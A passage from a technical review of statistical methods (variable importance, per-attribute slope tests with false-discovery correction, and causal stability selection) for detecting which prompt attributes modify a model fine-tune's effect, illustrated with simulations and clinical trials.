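(Hines and colleagues print 3.375 as the Shapley value of $X_1$. This must be a slip, because Shapley values add up to the total variance and theirs would add up to 9. Since the pairs are independent of each other, the Shapley value here is just the average of 0.75 and 4.)

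The scores for $X_1$ differ so much because of its partner, $X_2$. When $X_1$ rises by one unit, $X_2$ rises by half a unit on average, so the effect rises by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 units. Alone, $X_1$ therefore explains a variance of 2² = 4. But $X_2$ already predicts a quarter of the variance of $X_1$, so $X_1$ adds only 0.75 once $X_2$ is known. $X_3$ has the same weight in the true effect and the same leave-one-out score as $X_1$, but its keep-one-in score is a quarter as large because its partner has no influence on the effect.

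$X_4$ has no influence on the effect, but keep-one-in and Shapley give it credit because it is correlated with $X_3$. Whether reporting $X_4$ would be a false discovery depends on how false discovery is defined. If $X_4$ is "the user is a nurse" and $X_3$ is "mentions medication", the fine-tune does have a different average effect on nurses. That finding is useful for identifying which users lose out, but not for deciding what to repair in the training data.

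Any of the three scores can come out near zero for an attribute that matters. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, list when this happens:

| Situation | Scores that must be close to zero |
|---|---|
| The attribute predicts the effect only through interactions with others | Keep-one-in |
| It is highly correlated with one other attribute | Leave-one-out |
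| It is highly correlated with many other attributes | Leave-one-out, Shapley |
| It is predictive only in combination with some of the others | Keep-one-in, leave-one-out |
| It is predictive only in combination with all of the others | Keep-one-in, Shapley |

An interaction between two attributes can hide both from keep-one-in importance. Suppose a fine-tune adds 10 points on Korean prompts that mention medication and on English prompts that don't, and subtracts 10 points on all others. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the average effect is zero in each language, and also zero with or without a mention of medication. Both attributes therefore have a keep-one-in importance of zero, although together they explain all of the variation in the effect. Correlation can hide attributes from leave-one-out importance. If two attributes mark exactly the same prompts, dropping either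 one loses no information, so both score zero however strongly they predict the effect.

Automatically generated attributes overlap a great deal, so the rows on correlation are the most worrying. With 500 attributes and only 200 prompts, any one attribute can usually be reproduced from the other 499. Shapley values work better when an attribute has a single near-duplicate, but they need an estimate for every subset of attributes, which means 64 estimates for six attributes and $2^{500}$ for 500. In a problem with five attributes, Morzywołek and colleagues avoided this by sampling 40 random orders, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Hines and colleagues also suggest treating a group of related attributes as one, which is probably the most realistic option for a long list.

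### Why zero is the hardest value to test

Hines and colleagues prove an approximate normality that holds only if the true importance is above zero. This is a serious gap, because most attributes in a generated set of 500 presumably have zero importance.

The trouble comes from squaring. Take one yes/no attribute whose true gap in effect is $\delta$, and let the estimated gap be $\delta + e$, where $e$ is sampling error. Importance is proportional to the square of the gap:

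$$(\delta + e)^2 = \delta^2 + 2\delta e + e^2.$$

If $\delta$ is well away from zero, the error in the estimate is mostly $2\delta e$, which is normally distributed because $e$ is, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\delta$ is zero, only $e^2$ is left, which shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$, but is never negative and is heavily skewed. In the medication example, the gap has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if medication had no importance, the estimated gap squared would average about 81, and the estimated importance about 13 square points.

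The usual standard error accounts only for $2\delta e$. In this simple case, dividing the estimated importance by that standard error gives half the ordinary test statistic for the gap, so a 5% test would reject only if the gap were nearly four standard errors from zero. Hines and colleagues warn that the test is too cautious in this way.

With machine-learning estimates, the intervals can instead contain the true value too rarely. When an attribute has zero importance, $\tau$ and $\tau_{-j}$ are the same function, so every user's true contribution to $\hat\Theta_j$ is zero and only the difference between the two regressions' fitting errors remains. In Hines and colleagues' six-attribute simulation, with 5,000 observations per dataset, zero importance reduced the spread of the estimates but left their bias about the same, so the intervals were narrower but no better centred. The intervals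 for the leave-one-out importance of $X_4$, which is zero, contained the true value too rarely. Coverage was closer to 95% for its keep-one-in importance, which is 0.25.

The total variance of the CATE has the same problem when the effect is the same for everyone. Levy and colleagues (2021), whose simulations Sánchez-Becerra cites, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance as little as 32% of the time. In Sánchez-Becerra's own simulations, coverage fell as low as 45%, and a larger sample did not improve it when the true variance was zero. These figures somewhat overstate the risk of false discovery. In a design with ten attributes and 2,500 observations, no more than 5% of the conventional intervals lay wholly above the true variance, so most of the intervals that missed it must have lain below. When the true variance is zero, an interval below it contains only negative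 numbers, so an analyst can see that something has gone wrong.

### Tests that allow for zero importance

Hines and colleagues address this problem by estimating $\mathrm{var}\{\tau(X)\}$ from one half of the data and $\mathrm{var}\{\tau_{-j}(X)\}$ from the other. The two estimates are then independent and approximately normal, so their difference is approximately normal too, even when the true variances are equal. The estimates are less precise because each uses only half the users. The method also requires $\mathrm{var}\{\tau_{-j}(X)\}$ to be above zero, so the remaining attributes must explain some variation in the effect. If the fine-tune affects all prompts alike, in which case every finding would be false, both variances are zero and the normal approximation fails again.

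Morzywołek and colleagues tried this remedy on simulated data with five attributes and between 250 and 2,000 observations. It worked much better when they fitted the underlying models with smooth curves than with random forests, but it didn't keep the false positive rate near the intended level in either case. They ran the comparison by adapting Hines and colleagues' published code and were promoting a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful.

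Sánchez-Becerra keeps the squared quantity and works out its distribution properly. The method suits experiments in which the analyst knows the propensity score, and runs in three steps:

1. On one part of the data, use any machine-learning method to build a predicted effect $S(x)$.
2. On the other part, run a regression to see how strongly the real effect rises with $S$. Call the slope $\beta$.
3. Estimate the variance as $\hat\beta^2$ times the variance of $S$.

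The error in this estimate has a chi-square part, which dominates when the true variance is near zero, and a normal part, which dominates when it is far from zero. For each candidate value of the true variance, the analyst computes the error's distribution and includes the candidate in the confidence interval if the observed estimate would be unsurprising. When the candidate is zero, this check reduces to an ordinary test of whether the slope is zero, which involves no squares.

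In the simulations, these intervals contained the true variance about 95% of the time, including when it was zero. Coverage was lower for variances just above zero, and somewhat lower with 40 attributes than with ten. The error that matters most for false discoveries is an interval that lies wholly above the true variance. In large samples this happens at most 5% of the time, however poor the machine learning, because a badly predicted effect $S$ can only lead to understating the variance.

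The reanalysis of an experiment in Malawi shows what an evaluator could report. The economist Dizon-Ross had given parents clearer information about their children's school results and measured how their beliefs changed. The part of that effect explained by children's test scores had a standard deviation equal to 40% of the spread of beliefs in the control group (95% interval 32% to 48%). For parents' years of education, the figure was 5% (0% to 13%). For scores and 12 other characteristics together it was still 40%, so the others added practically nothing. When the lasso finds no attribute worth using, $S$ is constant and the interval shrinks to exactly zero, as it did for parents' education with a different outcome. Such an interval doesn't prove that there is no variation, because the lasso may have missed it.

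Sánchez-Becerra's intervals are for the variance explained by a chosen set of attributes. The set can be all of them or just one, so the intervals work for total and keep-one-in importance but not for leave-one-out importance. For a single yes/no attribute such as medication, testing whether the explained variance is zero is the same as an ordinary test of the gap between the two slices, so measuring variance gives the evaluator a size and an interval but no new p-value.

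For leave-one-out importance and Shapley values, Morzywołek and colleagues avoid the square in a different way. They estimate the whole function $\tau(x) - \tau_{-j}(x)$, the change in the predicted effect for each combination of attributes. This function can be positive or negative, so zero is not at the edge of its possible range. Because the function is so rough, estimates of it improve more slowly than usual as the sample grows, so they smooth it by replacing its value at each point with a weighted average in which similar cases count for more. The weights come from a formula called a kernel. With a suitable kernel, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is, so a test on the smoothed function is a valid test of the attribute. The test statistic is the overall size of the estimated smoothed function, and the analyst finds the cutoff by bootstrapping, which means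 resampling the data many times to see how large the function gets by chance.

In 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting, this test kept false positives near the intended level for all three kinds of importance, with both five and ten attributes. Its power was low in small samples, starting at 250 observations, but improved substantially as samples grew to 2,000. It was better than Hines and colleagues' test at detecting an attribute whose influence was smooth, and worse when the influence oscillated rapidly. The low power matters more for an evaluation like the one in the example, where the trouble with oscillation may matter little because the influence of a yes/no attribute cannot oscillate.

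Morzywołek and colleagues also applied the test to 597 people in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, with six attributes. Country and level of neutralising antibodies before vaccination were important by both the keep-one-in and Shapley measures. People who started with fewer antibodies gained more from the vaccine. The kernel test does not correct for the number of attributes, so the researchers advise doing so separately, and they used BH in their own analysis.

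### Other ways to compute the same quantity

Bénard and Josse (2023), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, estimate the leave-one-out share with a causal forest, a version of the random forest that predicts effects instead of outcomes. They grow the forest with every attribute, grow it again without attribute $j$, and compare the predictions. If the missing attribute influences both the effect and the choice of model, the second forest predicts the effect incorrectly, so they add a correction term. That term is zero when a coin flip decides the model. The approach works only with causal forests, and its theory assumes attributes that vary continuously, which excludes yes/no attributes like those in the example.

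Refitting takes extra compute and also adds noise to the importance estimate, because the full and reduced models each have their own errors. For a weak attribute, the difference between those errors can be much larger than the attribute's importance. *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) introduces PermuCATE, an algorithm that avoids this problem by fitting one CATE model and changing the data instead. It replaces each user's value of attribute $j$ with a random one and measures how much worse the model predicts the pseudo-outcomes.

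The random value has to be plausible given the user's other attributes. Shuffling the attribute among users would produce impossible cases, such as a Korean prompt with no Korean characters, and attributes that only correlate with a real modifier would produce false positives. PermuCATE instead predicts attribute $j$ from the other attributes and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. For a yes/no attribute, it draws a new value using a probability from a logistic regression. The algorithm then halves the rise in squared error, because the original and new values are equally likely given the other attributes, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. The result estimates the same $\Theta_j$ as leave-one-out refitting.

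This works well if predicting an attribute from the other attributes is easier than predicting the effect. Paillard and colleagues think it usually is in medicine. It seems at least as likely for prompts, since an evaluator can tag any number of ungraded prompts to learn how the attributes are related.

They compared PermuCATE with refitting in several settings:

- On Hines and colleagues' six-attribute example, both methods kept false positives below 5%, and PermuCATE needed a smaller sample to detect each of the three real modifiers.
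- With 50 attributes, ten of which mattered, the two had similar variances when the true effect was linear. When it was a polynomial with interactions, PermuCATE's variance was much lower, sometimes by orders of magnitude, especially in small samples.
- PermuCATE also had more power with 50 and with 100 attributes, and lost less of it than refitting did when the number rose to 100.
- On real attributes of 747 infants with simulated outcomes, PermuCATE had more power with all three learning methods that they tried. Refitting a neural network produced too many false positives, probably because each new round of training added its own randomness.

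PermuCATE's advantage over refitting is convincing because it appears in different settings and has a clear cause. Its absolute performance is less certain, because Paillard and colleagues based the power figures for 50 and 100 attributes on ten simulated datasets each, and computed the p-values for the infants from 100 simulated repetitions of the study, which an analyst with a single dataset would not have. PermuCATE also has the weaknesses of the quantity it estimates. Like refitting, it gives a near-duplicate attribute a score close to zero, and it is still estimating a squared quantity when the true importance is zero.

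Paillard and colleagues restrict their method to a few hundred attributes at most. With more, they expect correlation between attributes to push the importance of each towards zero and the test to lose its power, so they suggest testing groups of attributes instead. Like the kernel test, PermuCATE does not correct for the number of attributes tested.

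## Second view: test each attribute separately and correct for the number of tests

Leave-one-out importance requires a regression that predicts the effect from all the attributes at once. Fitting that regression is the hardest step when there are 200 users and 500 attributes. Boileau and colleagues argue that an analyst who only wants to know which attributes modify the effect can skip it. They estimate how the effect changes with each attribute separately, ignoring the other 499, and then correct for the number of tests.

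Boileau, Qi and colleagues (2022) wrote *A Flexible Approach for Predictive Biomarker Discovery* with cancer trials in mind, which often measure more genes than they have patients. Analysts of such trials usually estimated the CATE with a method like the lasso and reported whichever genes it kept. But the lasso keeps the right genes only if few of them matter and their correlations are mild enough, and nobody can verify those conditions from the data. The paper notes that laboratories spend limited money following up false positives, and that useless genes dilute the signal in diagnostic tests.

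### The slope for one attribute

The importance of attribute $j$ is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the effect from that attribute:

$$\Psi_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\{Y(1) - Y(0),\, X_j\}}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$$

For prompt length, this is roughly how much the effect changes with each extra word. For a yes/no attribute it is simpler still. Let $p$ be the share of prompts in the slice, and let $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$ be the average effects inside and outside it. The covariance is $p(1-p)(\tau_{\text{in}} - \tau_{\text{out}})$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

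$$\Psi_j = \tau_{\text{in}} - \tau_{\text{out}}.$$

For medication prompts, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−20) = −3.2 and the variance is 0.16, so the slope is −20 points, the same gap as before. This doesn't assume linearity, because a straight line can always pass through two points.

Squaring the slope and multiplying by the attribute's variance gives 400 × 0.16 = 64, the keep-one-in importance of medication. The slope is much easier to test than the importance. It can be negative or positive, so zero is in the middle of its range, and its estimate is approximately normal there as elsewhere. But the slope does not reflect how many prompts are in the slice. Like the variance, it does not show by itself whether the fine-tune harms anyone, so an evaluator should also report the effects inside and outside the slice.

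### From the slope to a p-value

When each user meets only one model, the evaluator regresses the pseudo-outcomes on the attribute:

$$\hat\Psi_j = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)\,\hat\varphi_i}{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2}$$

Statisticians call this the one-step estimator because it corrects the outcome model's estimate once. For a yes/no attribute, it is the average pseudo-outcome inside the slice minus the average outside it.

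The standard error comes from each user's contribution to the estimate,

$$\hat D_{ij} = \frac{(x_{ij} - \bar x_j)\{\hat\varphi_i - \hat\Psi_j (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)\}}{\hat V_j},$$

where $\hat V_j$ is the attribute's variance in the sample. The evaluator averages the squares of these contributions, divides by the number of users and takes the square root. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a $z$ statistic, and the normal distribution turns that into a p-value.

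Suppose a live test has the same invented effects on medication prompts and other prompts, and a coin flip sends each of 200 users to one of the two models. Suppose also that the outcome model is very poor and predicts a score of 0.7 for everyone under both models. Each pseudo-outcome is then the user's actual score minus 0.7, multiplied by 2 for users of the fine-tuned model and by −2 for users of the original.

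| Model the user met | Response | Pseudo-outcome | Medication users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Acceptable | 0.6 | 13 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned | Unacceptable | −1.4 | 7 | 20 |
| Original | Acceptable | −0.6 | 16 | 56 |
| Original | Unacceptable | 1.4 | 4 | 24 |
| **Average pseudo-outcome** | | | **−0.15** | **+0.05** |

The slope is −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20, which is correct even though the outcome model predicts no effect on anyone. Its standard error is 0.156, so $z$ is −1.28 and the p-value is 0.20. The same gap had a p-value of 0.04 when both models answered every prompt, because the standard error was only about 9 points. The gap in the live test would have to be about 58 points to pass BH on its own among 500 attributes with a 10% target. The evaluator could instead detect a 20-point gap with about 1,700 users.

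Simple subtraction gives the same result here. The acceptance rate falls from 80% to 65% for medication users and rises from 70% to 75% for the others. The difference between those changes is −20 points, with nearly the same standard error. Boileau and colleagues criticise the older practice of fitting one small regression per attribute because it assumes straight-line relationships, but that assumption always holds for a yes/no attribute in a randomised test. The double-robust version is worth the extra work if the outcome model predicts scores well enough to shrink the standard error, users choose their own model, or the attribute is a number.

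The full procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the outcome model, and the propensity model if necessary, with cross-fitting, and compute one pseudo-outcome per user.
2. For each attribute in turn, compute the slope, standard error and p-value.
3. Apply BH to the 500 p-values.

Only the first step uses machine learning. With five groups of users, the evaluator fits the outcome model five times and uses the resulting 200 pseudo-outcomes to test all 500 attributes. Leave-one-out importance would need another 2,500 regressions.

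Boileau and colleagues also offer a targeted maximum likelihood (TML) estimator, which applies the correction earlier. For each attribute, it adjusts the outcome model's predictions with a one-parameter logistic regression until the average correction is about zero, then takes the slope of the adjusted predictions. The adjusted predictions stay between 0 and 1, so the estimated effect in a slice cannot exceed 100 points. The two estimators behave identically in large samples but can differ noticeably in small ones, where TML is especially erratic if some users had almost no chance of getting one of the models.

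Both estimators are available in unihtee, a free R package. The user lists the candidate modifiers and the attributes to adjust for, then chooses an estimator and an absolute or relative effect. The output is a table of slopes, standard errors, confidence intervals, and p-values before and after BH. Boileau's *Univariate Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* demonstrates the package on 500 simulated observations with ten attributes, two of which have true slopes of 1 and −1. The estimates for those two are 1.04 and −0.87, and none of the other eight has a p-value below 0.2. Attributes with several categories, such as language, must first be converted to yes/no columns, according to the package's tutorial, insightsengineering's *using unihtee*. Cross-fitting is optional, but advisable with 500 attributes.

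### Why 500 attributes do not bias the slope

The slope's bias is a weighted average of the pseudo-outcomes' bias, which is a product of errors in the propensity score and the outcome model:

$$\frac{E[\{X_j - E(X_j)\}\,\text{bias}(X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$$

In a coin-flip test, that product is zero for every user and this whole expression is also zero, whether there are five attributes or 50,000. A long list of attributes may make the outcome model inaccurate, but that only widens the confidence intervals.

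Leave-one-out importance lacks this protection because it also requires accurate CATE regressions, and randomizing by coin flip does not make them accurate. The slope does not require them, which is the main theoretical reason to prefer it when there are more attributes than prompts.

Without randomisation, the advantage mostly disappears. Boileau and colleagues concede that, with many attributes, the two models are then accurate enough only under assumptions about smoothness and sparsity. They allow the analyst to choose the attributes to adjust for separately from the attributes to test. If an evaluator knows that only experience and language influence which model people choose, the propensity model can use only those two.

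Some conditions must hold even in a randomised test. Every attribute must vary in the sample and have a bounded range. A yes/no attribute meets both conditions if at least one prompt has it and at least one lacks it. With cross-fitting, the outcome model must converge to a fixed function as the data grow, though it need not be the correct one. The cases must also be independent draws from one population, so fifty paraphrases of a single prompt do not count as fifty cases.

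The normal approximation may be a bigger problem in practice. The theorem guarantees it for one attribute at a time as the number of users grows. With 500 attributes, however, BH relies on p-values near 0.0002, and the approximation is least reliable that far in the tails, particularly for a slice of ten or twenty users. Boileau and colleagues suggest an empirical Bayes method that stabilizes the standard errors when there are many tests and few observations. Setting a minimum slice size before looking at the results would also help.

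### Ratios lose the protection

For relative effects, Boileau and colleagues define a second slope, which replaces the difference $\mu_1(X) - \mu_0(X)$ with the difference in logarithms, $\log\mu_1(X) - \log\mu_0(X)$. Its estimators need a correct outcome model even when the propensity score is known, so they are not double-robust. The outcome model's error also has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

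The logarithm causes this because it is curved, while the correction is linear. Suppose the true rate is 0.8 and the outcome model predicts 0.6. The absolute version should add 0.2, and with a known propensity score its correction adds exactly 0.2 on average. The relative version should add log(0.8/0.6), or 0.288, but its correction divides the residual by the prediction and adds 0.2/0.6, or 0.333. Adding more users does not remove the excess of 0.046 unless the outcome model improves.

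Dividing by the prediction also causes trouble when outcomes are rare. In the fine-tuning study by Gupta and colleagues, harmful answers fell from 3.2% to 0.3%. If an evaluator applied the relative version to a coin-flip test with those rates, one harmful answer from the fine-tuned model would add about 665 to a pseudo-outcome whose average should be around −2.4.

The tutorial by insightsengineering describes the relative version as generally more sensitive and informative for yes/no outcomes. That may hold when the outcome model is good. In a simulation by Boileau and colleagues with yes/no outcomes, no randomisation and 100 mildly correlated attributes, the relative one-step estimator needed at least 500 observations to keep the FDR reliably at 5%. With TML, the FDR exceeded 5% at every sample size, although it came close at 2,000. For a randomised comparison of two models, the absolute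 version is the safer default.

### Near-duplicates and companions

Boileau and colleagues also object that leave-one-out measures give near-duplicate attributes scores close to zero. They expect the problem to grow with the number of attributes, since a longer list is more likely to contain a near-duplicate of any given one. In the 2022 paper they go further and call the leave-one-out framework inappropriate for finding modifiers in high dimensions. The slope avoids this problem because it ignores the other attributes.

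A score of zero still correctly measures what an attribute adds to the other 499. But when the 500 attributes overlap, nearly all of them may score zero.

The slope also errs in the opposite direction. In the six-attribute example by Hines and colleagues, $X_4$ has no influence of its own but has a slope of 0.5, so given enough data the test is certain to reject the null hypothesis of a zero slope. BH does not protect an evaluator who counts that rejection as a false discovery, because it limits only rejections of true null hypotheses, and this one is false.

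Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, who use the conditional definition, simulated 1,000 cases with 100 correlated attributes, ten of them modifiers, and ran BH on the true effects to rule out estimation error. The FDR still exceeded its target, largely because of the correlation, in their view. Every attribute in their design is correlated at least slightly with every other, so almost all 100 would count as modifiers under the marginal definition, and BH could make very few false discoveries. Their result is therefore compatible with the theory of Boileau and colleagues, but it shows a weakness in the marginal definition, which is that when all attributes are slightly related, the list of "true" modifiers grows with the sample until it includes nearly every attribute.

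As one remedy, Boileau and colleagues suggest instead testing the null hypothesis that the slope lies between $-m$ and $m$, where $m$ is the smallest gap worth acting on. An evaluator who set $m$ at 5 points would need evidence that a gap exceeds 5 points, which excludes attributes only weakly correlated with the one that changes the fine-tune's effect. Strongly correlated attributes, such as "the user is a nurse" if most medication questions come from nurses, would still pass.

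### Modifiers that a slope cannot detect

A straight line can miss a curved relationship. If a fine-tune takes 10 points off short and long prompts and adds 20 to medium ones, and the three lengths are equally spaced and equally common, the slope for length is zero. Boileau and colleagues recommend testing the square of an attribute for a suspected pattern like this, and other transformations for other shapes. Splitting length into yes/no bands would also work, but would require more tests.

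A slope cannot miss a curve when an attribute is yes/no. But the slope can be zero for attributes that matter only in combination, such as language and medication in the earlier example, and keep-one-in importance has the same problem. The evaluator could add "Korean and mentions medication" as a separate attribute. Doing this for every pair of 500 attributes would add 124,750 tests, and the p-value threshold for a single finding would drop from 0.0002 to below one in a million.

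This blind spot also matters when the tests are used to filter attributes before modelling. Boileau and colleagues suggest running the tests first and then modelling the CATE with only the attributes that pass, and *Guidance on Individualized Treatment Rule Estimation in High Dimensions* (2023) considers the same kind of filter as a way to make treatment rules easier to estimate. A company deciding which model should answer which prompt could try this. But the filter would discard any attribute that matters only in combination with others, and effects estimated on the same data used to choose the attributes would tend to look too large.

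### What the method found in two cancer trials

The trial closest to the evaluator's situation compared two treatments for advanced kidney cancer in 148 patients, with 500 genes as candidate modifiers and a yes/no outcome for whether the patient responded. Boileau and colleagues reported 92 genes at an FDR target of 5%, while two lasso-based methods selected 20 and 6. Of the 92 genes, 37 belong to a single family involved in making antibodies, so the list probably reflects far fewer than 92 separate differences between patients. Boileau and colleagues see this as an advantage because biologists find sets of related genes easier to interpret. They then grouped 810 patients from a later trial by their activity in the 92 genes. Whether they used three or four groups, one group responded much better to the newer treatment than to the older one. This is useful evidence from new patients, but the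 best of several groups will always look somewhat better than it is, and the result does not confirm any individual gene.

The breast-cancer application in the 2023 paper used data from 201 patients whose tumours produced too much of the protein HER2. Doctors had randomly assigned them to receive the drug trastuzumab or not. The outcome was the time until the cancer spread or the patient died, and the candidates were again the 500 genes that varied most. The researchers used TML because it had controlled false discoveries better than the one-step estimator in their simulated trials of this kind. The analysis took about 20 minutes on a personal computer.

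So many genes passed BH at 5% that the study added a second requirement, an estimated slope of at least 18 days of extra or lost benefit for each doubling of a gene's activity. Of the 500 genes, 220 still met both requirements. The top gene, EPPK1, had a slope of about −42 days. Previous research had linked each of the top five to breast cancer, and one of them, DUSP4, to resistance to trastuzumab.

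The links to earlier research are weak support, because a literature search on genes that vary a lot between tumours will often find a connection to cancer. The second requirement also weakens the guarantee, since BH limits the share of false discoveries in its whole list, not in a subset the analyst picks afterwards. A list with 44% of the candidates could mean that a few real differences between patients show up in many correlated genes, or that the p-values were too small for a sample of 201. The researchers wanted to check their results on other patients but had no suitable dataset.

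## Third view: control errors in the selected list by repeated subsampling

A list of 220 genes out of 500 is hard to act on, and importance scores yield a list only after someone chooses a cutoff. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi argue that people searching for effect modifiers need a short list with a stated limit on its errors. Their method, causal stability selection, runs a selection algorithm on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the attributes the algorithm picks consistently. They use the conditional definition of a modifier, so "the user is a nurse" is a false positive if the fine-tune's effect differs for nurses only because they ask about medication.

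### Voting over subsamples

The analyst chooses a CATE estimator, by default the DR-learner, and a base selector such as the lasso. In a live test with 200 users and 500 attributes, the evaluator

1. splits the users at random into two groups of 100;
2. estimates the CATE from one group and uses it to predict the effect on each user in the other;
3. runs the lasso on those predicted effects and records which attributes it keeps, at a range of penalties (a larger penalty keeps fewer attributes);
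4. swaps the groups and repeats steps 2 and 3;
5. repeats the whole process with 99 more random splits.

With more data, the groups used for selection can be smaller than half, which leaves more users for estimating the CATE.

For each attribute at each penalty, let $\hat\pi$ be the fraction of the 200 runs in which the lasso kept it. The attribute's score is $(2\hat\pi - 1)^3$ if $\hat\pi$ is above one half, and zero otherwise. An attribute kept in 60% of runs scores 0.008, and one kept in 90% scores 0.512. The evaluator averages each attribute's scores over the penalties and reports the attributes whose average reaches a threshold $\gamma$.

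This rule penalizes near-duplicate attributes. If two attributes mark the same prompts, and the lasso keeps one in half the runs and the other in the rest, both score zero.

### Why estimation and selection need different users

As in cross-fitting, the method predicts effects only for users the CATE model was not trained on. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi warn that otherwise the lasso could treat noise the model had overfitted as effect modification.

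In their simulations, a single split does little to prevent false discoveries, probably because the lasso is fitted to predictions rather than real scores. Suppose that the few users in one group who mentioned travel happened to do well with the fine-tuned model. The CATE model learns that mentioning travel raises the effect, so it predicts a large effect for everyone in the other group who mentions travel. The lasso then selects "mentions travel", although nothing in the second group's own scores supports it.

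Repeating the split helps because a coincidence in one group of 100 is often absent from another. But all the groups come from the same 200 users, so if travel happens to be associated with good results across the whole sample, most splits will show the same pattern.

### A limit on the expected number of false positives

The method's main guarantee is a bound that holds at any sample size. Suppose there are $p$ attributes and $B$ random splits, and the lasso keeps $q$ attributes on average in each run at a single penalty. Then the expected number of false positives is at most

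$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\frac{q^2}{B^2p} + \frac{3(B-1)\,q^4}{B^2p^3} + \frac{(B-1)(B-2)\,q^6}{B^2p^5}\right].$$

With several penalties, the bracket becomes an average over them.

The proof uses the share of splits in which the lasso keeps an attribute in both halves. An attribute's score cannot exceed the cube of that share. With many splits, the expected cube is close to the probability that the lasso keeps the attribute in both halves of three different splits. This requires six selections, so the probability would be $(q/p)^6$ if the lasso picked at random. By Markov's inequality, a score with this average reaches $\gamma$ with probability at most $(q/p)^6/\gamma$. Summing over at most $p$ false attributes gives $q^6/(\gamma p^5)$, which the bound approaches as $B$ grows.

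With 500 attributes, 100 splits and $\gamma = 0.1$, the lasso must keep an attribute in about 73% of runs for the evaluator to report it. At that threshold, the bound on false positives is 0.025 if the lasso keeps 50 attributes per run, 0.57 if it keeps 100, and 4.8 if it keeps 150, so the guarantee quickly becomes useless when a selector keeps too many attributes.

The bound works with any CATE estimator and any selector, but it needs one substantial assumption. For every attribute that is not a modifier, the selector must be no more likely to keep it in two, four or six groups at once than random selection would be. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi note that similar assumptions are standard for stability selection, and that theirs is weaker than earlier versions because it only has to hold on average over the penalties. An evaluator can't check this assumption, because that would require knowing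 which attributes are not modifiers.

There is reason to doubt the assumption when the fine-tune has no modifiers at all, which is the case that matters most for false discoveries. Every selection is then false, so the average attribute's chance of selection is exactly $q/p$. Because the groups overlap from one split to the next, an attribute that looks like a modifier by chance in the full sample tends to be selected repeatedly. Suppose an attribute's chance of selection is 15% in half of all possible datasets and 5% in the other half. Its average chance is 10%, and random picking at that rate would select it all six times with probability 1 in a million. If the six selections are independent within each dataset, the actual probability is 5.7 in a million. When there are real modifiers and the lasso finds them, the false attributes' average chance falls below $q/p$, which leaves some room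 for this effect.

A second set of theorems shows that the selected list converges to the list the same selector would produce from the true CATE. The theorems require the groups used for selection to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 14 for 200 users. But for small samples, Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi recommend groups of half the sample. With groups of 100, their upper bound on the number of disagreements between the two lists is above 30,000, for a test with only 500 attributes.

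Limiting the expected number of false positives is also different from limiting the FDR. Suppose there are no modifiers, and two methods each average one false positive per dataset. The first reports one false attribute in every dataset, so its FDR is 100%. The second reports ten false attributes in one dataset out of ten and none in the other nine, so its FDR is 10%.

To approximate FDR control, the software finds the longest list whose limit on false positives, divided by its length, is at most the target. For example, a list of ten attributes with a limit of one false positive would meet a target of 10%. The finite-sample guarantee does not apply to the FDR, because this method replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages and uses the data to set the limit.

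### Bowel cancer and birthweight

Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi tried the method on 862 patients from PRIME, a randomised trial that added the drug panitumumab to chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer. The outcome was whether a patient had gone a year without the cancer progressing. They used 603 patients for selection and held back 259. With an approximate FDR target of 10%, the method selected five of 30 candidate attributes: mutations in two sections of the KRAS gene (exons 2 and 4), age, platelet count, and the level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase.

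Doctors already knew that KRAS mutations make tumours resistant to drugs of this type, so the two mutations serve as a check on the method. In the held-back patients, only platelet count had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and patients with higher counts benefited less. The sample was too small to confirm or refute the other four.

The list also omits both of the almost identical attributes that record KRAS exon 3 mutations in the data. The trial's investigators had narrowed the patients who benefit to those without mutations in exons 2 to 4 of KRAS or of a related gene, NRAS. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi count the omission in the method's favour, because an ordinary regression had given the two attributes large coefficients with opposite signs. But if some subsamples select one attribute and some select the other, neither may be selected often enough to make the list, even if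 the mutation does change the drug's effect.

The other application gives stronger support. It used records of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania to estimate the effect of the mother's smoking on birthweight. From 3,249 of the births, the method selected two of 15 attributes, the mother's age and whether the baby was her first. In the remaining 1,393, smoking was associated with a birthweight 266 grams lower on average. The estimated reduction grew by about 15 grams for each year of the mother's age and was about 146 grams smaller for first babies. The intervals for both differences excluded zero, and earlier studies had reported both patterns. But smoking was not randomised, and the bound on false positives does not protect against unmeasured confounding.

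Both datasets have far more observations per attribute than the evaluator's. The selection step had about 20 patients per attribute in the cancer trial and 217 births per attribute in the other study, while an evaluator with 200 users and 500 attributes has 0.4 users per attribute.

### Running the lasso once and correcting the intervals

Zhao, Small and Ertefaie (2017), in *Selective inference for effect modification via the lasso*, run the lasso a single time and then adjust the confidence intervals for the fact that the lasso chose the attributes. They begin by estimating the propensity score $\pi(X)$ and $m(X)$, the score expected from a user's attributes without knowing which model the user met. Subtracting each from what actually happened gives

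$$Y - m(X) = \{Z - \pi(X)\}\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon.$$

This equation no longer contains the original model's expected score, so an attribute that only predicts that score no longer affects it. The next stage replaces $\tau(X)$ with a weighted sum of the attributes and fits the weights with the lasso. The attributes with non-zero weights make up the list.

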